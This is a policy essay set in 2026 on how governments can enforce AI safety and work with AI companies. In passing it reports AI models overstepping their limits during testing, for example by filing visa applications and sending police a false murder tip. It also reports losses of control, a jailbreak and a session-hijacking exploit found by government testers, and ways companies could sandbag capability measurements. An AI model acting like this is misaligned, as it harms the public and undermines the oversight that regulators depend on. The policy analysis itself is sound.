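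The department used export controls, which usually restrict what American companies sell abroad. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a draft rule for comment. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

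The legal grounds fit the restriction poorly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted access for foreigners from every country. The department also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit better. Anthropic could plausibly have relied on an exception in the regulations. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

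The export controls on Anthropic's latest models are strong evidence that a government will act against a leading developer despite worrying about China and growth. The controls were temporary, but they took effect within days of the release. They are weaker evidence that a government would enforce rules the companies had written. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to concerns about the release. But the government named no company rule that Anthropic had broken and published no test that the models could pass to regain access. Officials went from persuasion almost straight to the most severe sanctions in the enforcement pyramid.

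Axios counts the intervention over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a second case of "improvised regulation" that summer. Its legal basis is less clear, but officials may not have needed one, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival that refused an informal request.

### "Not optional"

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

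The officials called reporting "a critical national security obligation" but cited no statute. They mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier developers, presumably the Joint Commitment, but neither a voluntary agreement nor a task force's statement can create a legal duty to report. Curi and colleagues note that the statement also left unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report. The government described the use of its systems as "fraudulent", but the main federal law against lying to officials applies only to people who do so knowingly and wilfully. That would be hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its model was doing.

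The statement could still work as a threat, since the same administration had blocked Anthropic's models four months earlier. In November the task force reportedly tried an incentive instead, urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents (Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software company's site). Pilots who report incidents get similar protection. The offer helps only if not reporting is riskier for the company than reporting, so it is worth much less without a penalty for silence.

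### California takes OpenAI to court

California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI has the firmest legal basis of these actions. Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

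Part of the case concerns rules OpenAI wrote for itself. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and kept going when its safeguards were plainly not enough. If a court agrees, a company's promises about safety will be enforceable under ordinary consumer law, without the $1 million limit in SB 53. That would make the promises more reliable, but also give lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

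OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. It isn't very reassuring that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, but a court order against only one company could put it at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on with the same practices.

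Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has frustrated his investigation. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80-odd losses of control, and according to the complaint it answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, even a state that can demand documents is struggling to find out what happened.

California also has mixed interests. In October 2025, when OpenAI was changing its corporate structure, Bonta won concessions on safety and a commitment that the company would stay in the state (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He had something to lose by suing an employer he had bargained to keep, but he sued it a year later. However, the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years.

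### Can a private body punish its members?

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If membership were voluntary, the organisation could expel a member that broke its rules, provided it respected antitrust law. It would need an act of Congress to fine a company that hadn't joined or to keep a model off the market, and the Constitution limits the powers Congress can delegate.

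The Supreme Court set the basic limit on private rulemaking in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners' union agree on working hours and wages that would bind every other producer. The Court objected that this gave some companies power over the business of their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved or rejected them. A private body may therefore help to regulate an industry if a public agency makes the final decision.

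Recent cases have been about how early the agency must be able to review a decision. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, under a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the expulsion. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that this was probably unconstitutional, and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had the chance to review the case. The ruling was preliminary, and the court let FINRA's hearing go ahead.

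The legal fight over horse racing has lasted longer. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the FTC. The federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, so Congress gave the FTC that power a month later. In 2024 the same court upheld the authority's rule-writing power but struck down its enforcement power, because it could investigate, charge and punish people with too little FTC control. Two other appeals courts sided with the authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of a new ruling on another scheme in which a private company assisted a federal agency.

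A private AI body would be safest from a constitutional challenge if it ran tests and drafted rules while a federal agency could rewrite those rules and review penalties before they took effect. That review would slow down an emergency ban, so the agency would need the power to order one itself. But giving the agency more control brings back the political problem, because the body's toughest decisions would depend more on officials whom the president can dismiss.

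### An agency that can block releases

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could block a model that failed or reverse its release. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

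Amodei would limit the power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived soon afterwards, showed why a developer might want such limits. In November he went further and called for both "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a law to control the general pace of development.

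Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for years that digital companies need a specialised regulator. In October, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation could work if binding enforcement or federal oversight backed it up.

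Trump has rejected the idea of a regulator, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". There is a serious argument for relying on a president, since voters can remove a president but not an agency's staff, and a White House can act quickly without a new agency, as the June letter shows. But a company can't plan around one person's judgement, and the next president may judge differently. Gadinis sees the remark as a warning against creating any agency that the president would control.

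Congress could still make an agency less dependent on political will by changing what happens when officials do nothing. Under a system of fines, a company that breaks the rules can keep selling its model unless somebody decides to act. Under a licensing system like the FAA's, a model stays off the market until somebody approves it, so a timid or conflicted official who waits protects the public rather than the company. The companies would then pressure the people who approve models, as Boeing did with its own employees, so the law should also require officials to publish the reasons for their decisions.

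### Liability through the courts

States and private plaintiffs can sue AI companies without the president's approval. Besides California and Florida, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Private plaintiffs can sue even when no official wants to. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. A single judge may also be reluctant to stop an entire industry at their request.

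Liability works best for harms that are common enough to prove and small enough for a company to pay for. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, it can lose only $1 trillion, so it has a reason to take only about a tenth of the care that the danger justifies. Liability would have to be combined with compulsory tests or a power to stop a release before the harm occurs.

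| Route | Who must decide to act | What could hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Officials whom the president can dismiss | The president's interest in growth or in a particular company |
| Private standards body | Its staff, and then the agency that supervises it | Members' money, and the same president |
| State lawsuit | A state attorney general | Local jobs and taxes, or a federal law that overrides the state's |
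| Private lawsuit | Anyone with a legal right to sue | Cost, delay and the difficulty of proving harm |

The four routes depend on different people's willingness to act, so a company that has friends in the White House may still face Bonta or the European Commission. Several enforcers will sometimes contradict one another, and companies are right that this is expensive. But having several enforcers is also the best protection against any one government's conflict of interest, which is a strong reason for Congress to leave the states some power if it passes a federal law.

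### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of their agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The policy publication Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

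Some Republicans might join them. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, has proposed an office that could block a model's release, according to Gadinis, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until there is a new cabinet department for AI. Thune's proposal is much closer to Amodei's plan, so it is probably the more realistic starting point for a compromise. Congress could also attach AI rules to a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto.

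Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. They could demand the records that Bonta says OpenAI has withheld. They could also ask Commerce officials under oath why they blocked one company's models and what the company would have had to do to avoid the block.

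## Is wider collaboration between governments and AI companies realistic?

An AI company gives up almost nothing in some kinds of collaboration but could lose its lead in others. The table lists four kinds, starting with the least demanding.

| Collaboration | What a company gives up | What it gets | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Secrecy about its next model, and perhaps some weeks before release | Expert help in finding faults | Under way and voluntary |
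| Joint defence | Sole use of a warning or a tool | Safer software, grateful customers | Under way, though repairs are slow |
| Joint research | Know-how and part of its research budget | Results that would cost more to get alone | Shared computing for academics, but no joint laboratory |
| Limits on capability | Income from a better model, and perhaps its lead | The same restraint from rivals | Proposals only |

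### Testing by the government

In May 2026 CAISI signed new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These added to earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced unreleased models.

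Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to discuss hacking, and a determined criminal may get past the refusals anyway. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part. So a company has to trust officials with its most dangerous model, without its full safeguards, perhaps before its rivals know the model exists.

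In return, the company gets skilled testers who attack its products to help it find flaws. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI, they could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A company would want this service even if no competitor used it.

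CAISI has published few results for American models, and one of its most detailed reports, from September 2025, is about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding is useful, but CAISI also works to keep American AI ahead, so it had an obvious reason to publish it. It doesn't appear to have ranked American developers against one another in the same way. It also can't make a company act on a bad result, since the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements".

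President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 built on this voluntary approach. He had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order focuses on hacking and directs agencies to develop classified tests of what models can do in a cyberattack and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

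A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government together choose these outside organisations, which get the model before the public does, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that trusted partners may also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continue working with the government.

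The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that agencies had 60 days to act on it. That period ended on 1 August, three days before the White House meeting that produced the unpublished framework, so the framework presumably resulted from the order.

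Classified tests, like the secret ones Hassabis wants, are hard to train for. But a company whose model crosses the threshold can't easily dispute the finding, and its rivals can't check that the agency treats everyone alike. The 30 days may add little delay if government testers work while the company finishes its own checks, but a company that is otherwise ready to launch loses a month of sales.

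Most leading developers will probably take part in voluntary reviews. In June, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's newest models after the company turned down an informal request to delay them, and developers invited to a review since then will consider that when deciding whether to accept.

### Project Glasswing

Joint defence requires a company to help others against a shared threat. AI developers already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the largest effort so far has been Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals had a similar tool.

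The partners included Microsoft, which competes with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

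Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the more serious ones and confirmed that about 91 per cent were real. But the projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

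The gap between findings and fixes then widened. The security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings by early November, with 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

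These figures make Glasswing look worse than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs in its own products. Many of the 37,966 findings had also not yet reached anyone who could repair them. At the end of November Anthropic gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed patches, still only about 12 per cent of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

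The severity of the flaws is also unclear. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while its ledger listed 202.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why its own totals disagree. Schneier's claim that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws is harder to accept, because the UK's AI Security Institute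 reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

Incentives explain much of the difference between the partners and the volunteers. Mozilla repaired Firefox because Firefox is its product. An unpaid maintainer who receives forty reports has forty more problems to deal with, and most of the benefit goes to companies that use the code for free. Anthropic has begun supporting an open-source foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports, but the companies and governments that depend on this software could also pay for the repairs.

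Anthropic gave up some immediate income by holding Mythos back, but gained publicity and a close relationship with dozens of large customers. In June it extended Project Glasswing beyond the first 50 or so partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and in October it merged the project with another programme into three levels of access. It wouldn't have kept expanding a scheme that was bad for business, so this kind of collaboration should last. But Anthropic decided who got the model first, and organisations left out had to wait while their competitors fixed their software. The June order would give the government a part in such choices.

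### What Sematech's members would not share

Joint research requires companies to share knowledge that they might otherwise sell. The best-known American attempt is Sematech, a consortium of chipmakers that began in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Its 14 founding members included IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

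The founders meant to develop better manufacturing methods together in a shared factory in Austin, Texas. But the members competed on those methods, which determined how many of a company's chips worked and therefore its costs. Companies were reluctant to bring their best techniques to a factory where their rivals' engineers also worked.

Sematech turned instead to the companies that made chipmaking machines. Its members bought from mostly the same suppliers, so each gained if the machines improved, and none had to reveal how it used them. Sematech paid for new equipment, tested it and agreed on common requirements, so a supplier no longer had to satisfy 14 customers separately. Not every investment worked. GCA, which made machines that print circuits onto silicon, closed in 1993 despite Sematech's support because too few chipmakers would buy from it.

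American chipmakers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, and in 1994 Sematech's board decided that it would not need federal money after 1996. By then the consortium had received more than $800 million. The recovery also had other causes. Japan's economy had slumped, a trade agreement had restricted Japanese pricing, and Intel was growing fast by selling processors for personal computers. Smaller chipmakers complained that the consortium served large ones, and three founding members left.

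In *High-tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tried to estimate how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Members should have spent more than comparable companies if Sematech committed them to useful research that they would otherwise have left to others, and less if it let them avoid duplicating one another's work. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that Sematech cut members' research spending by about 9 per cent, or $300 million a year.

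This may be good, since 14 companies don't each need to make the same discovery. But it weakens the case for the subsidy. If membership saved the companies more than they paid in, they could have financed Sematech themselves, and the public money probably did not increase total research. The estimate also depends on how similar non-members were to members, because companies chose whether to join.

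A joint laboratory for AI safety could lead its members to cut their own safety spending, as Sematech's members cut their own research spending. In the model of Gordon and colleagues, firms that share security findings also spend less themselves. Cutting duplicated tests would be a sensible saving, but it would be a loss if companies also dropped research that might have caught something the joint laboratory missed. Governments could make their contribution conditional on each member maintaining its own safety budget.

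Sematech's shift towards working with suppliers is a better model for AI developers than its original plan. Developers could jointly pay for things they all use and none of them sells, such as test questions, software for monitoring agents, and secure computers on which outsiders can examine a model without being able to copy it. They could do this without showing competitors how they train their models.

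### A public laboratory for AI

Several proposals go further and would have governments pay for shared AI research. Some would only provide computing power. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and access to models, partly donated by companies such as Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. California's SB 53 also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the state provides funding. Companies lose almost nothing by supporting such schemes and may gain future employees and customers. But the schemes don't bring together researchers from rival developers.

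*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution with its own researchers and computers to work on trustworthy AI, at a cost of tens of billions of euros. The model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that some two dozen countries finance together. The comparison is limited because AI, unlike particle physics, is a commercial industry. A public AI laboratory would compete with private companies for chips and researchers, and its best results would be worth a great deal to whichever company used them first. The laboratory could still do safety research that no company has a reason to pay for, and publish all of it.

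*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes something far more ambitious. Member countries would allow one international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race between companies because they could no longer work at the frontier. It would also put enormous power in one institution and require every important country to enforce the ban. Frontier developers all have a commercial reason to support cheap computing for universities, but none has one to support the consortium.

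### A limit on how capable AI can become

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

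Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The proposal does suggest a way to measure progress, which OpenAI's chief scientist had explained eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

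The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each word, the model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it always gives the correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A better model might give the correct word a probability of one in two, for a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means a more capable model. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

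Perplexity has advantages over both ordinary tests and limits on computing power. Models eventually score close to 100 per cent on an ordinary test, which then can't distinguish between them, but they can nearly always get a little better at predicting text. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in efficiency, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

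Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Within two weeks, two direct rivals had each published information that companies rarely share, which is better evidence of goodwill than most of what they have signed.

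Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

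A limit on loss could even make AI more dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage in which models can learn to get high scores by cheating. They could also use the wait to prepare better training methods, then jump ahead once the limit loosened.

### A measure that rivals can trust

Companies also have several ways to manipulate the figure. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words, and each company cuts up text differently. Suppose a model gives a ten-word passage a probability of about one in a million. The company can cut the passage into more or fewer tokens without changing that probability:

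| Tokens in the passage | Probability of each token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 16 |

The model predicts the passage equally well in all three rows. A company could report 2 to boast, or 16 to stay under a capability limit. An examiner can prevent this by measuring predictions per character instead of per token, if everyone uses the same text.

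Choosing the text causes more trouble. If it is public, a model may have memorized it and will look more capable than it is. If companies know what kind of text the examiner uses, they can leave similar text out of training, so that the model scores lower but stays almost as useful to customers. Examiners have long experience of catching inflated scores, because companies want high marks on ordinary tests. Under a capability limit, companies have a reason to want low scores, and deliberately lowered scores are harder to catch because the model may really be weak. A company could also submit an older or deliberately weakened version of its model.

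An independent examiner would therefore need secret test text and enough access to confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic could do much of this. The examiner would also have to test the finished model's abilities, because reinforcement learning adds to them. That brings back the problem that researchers don't agree on how to measure danger.

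Rivals need all this because a limit, like any shared rule, harms a company most when others evade it. OpenAI might abandon the limit if it suspected, even wrongly, that Google had secretly exceeded it.

In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company individually adopts the common limits and commits not to cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. This may reduce the antitrust risk, but any company would be free to withdraw. According to Mowshowitz, Altman has suggested that the signatories of the White House accord discuss perplexity as part of their work on best practices. It would be useful for them to agree on how to measure it, and they could do so long before they agree on a limit.

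### China and other developers outside the accord

Government testing already extends beyond the accord. Microsoft declined to sign it but has an agreement with CAISI. CAISI can also test a Chinese model without the developer's help if the developer has released the weights, as DeepSeek has. Outsiders can likewise measure perplexity if they have the model as it was after pretraining. An open Chinese model may be easier to check than a closed American one, although outsiders cannot see anything the Chinese developer has not released.

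A limit that bound only American companies would use up their lead over Chinese competitors. If they were six months ahead and agreed to work at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress while the Chinese companies made twelve, losing the lead. In practice it might shrink more slowly, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. American companies can bear a short slowdown more easily than a permanent limit.

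ABC News describes three international agreements that Amodei considers possible, from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. They could require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. They could also limit how fast AI can improve itself, which he compares with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. An AI limit would be harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show what model is being trained inside a data centre.

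In his November essay, Amodei also says the United States should keep its controls on chip exports to China. China could reasonably suspect that a limit was meant to keep it behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that without them China would have less reason to negotiate, because it would expect to catch up. Either way, American negotiators would be asking China to accept a limit while denying it the means to reach that limit quickly.

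The talks in autumn 2026 settled very little of this. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced that the US and Chinese governments would have a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

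If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese banks, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent the Chinese government from treating the attack as an act of war. Both countries would benefit from that even if they agreed on nothing else. But the two governments announced no common tests, no limit on capability and no way to check each other's laboratories, so they have not yet reached even the easiest of Amodei's three agreements.

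America's allies may not simply adopt its arrangements either. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

### Which collaboration pays without a rival's cooperation?

Current incentives support testing and joint defence fairly well, because a company can benefit from both even if its competitors don't take part. A company that lets CAISI test its model learns about its model's faults, and Mozilla's users are safer with 271 fewer flaws in Firefox even if no other browser maker joins Glasswing. These incentives may not be enough when a test threatens to delay an important product, or when software that has no owner needs repairs that someone must pay for.

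Joint research has similar support if it is limited to shared tools. A company can justify contributing because it saves money, as Sematech's members could. That incentive disappears when researchers have to share the methods that make one model better than another, so a common laboratory for building frontier AI is unlikely unless governments force companies to join.

Limits on capability have the least support, because a company that adopts one alone bears the full burden and gets little of the benefit. A law could change this by binding all American companies at once, and it could reach some foreign companies by making compliance a condition of access to the American market. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic could let the same evaluator measure both companies' models on the same secret text. Neither would have to slow down, and the result would show whether they can agree on a measurement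 before anyone asks them to follow a limit based on it.
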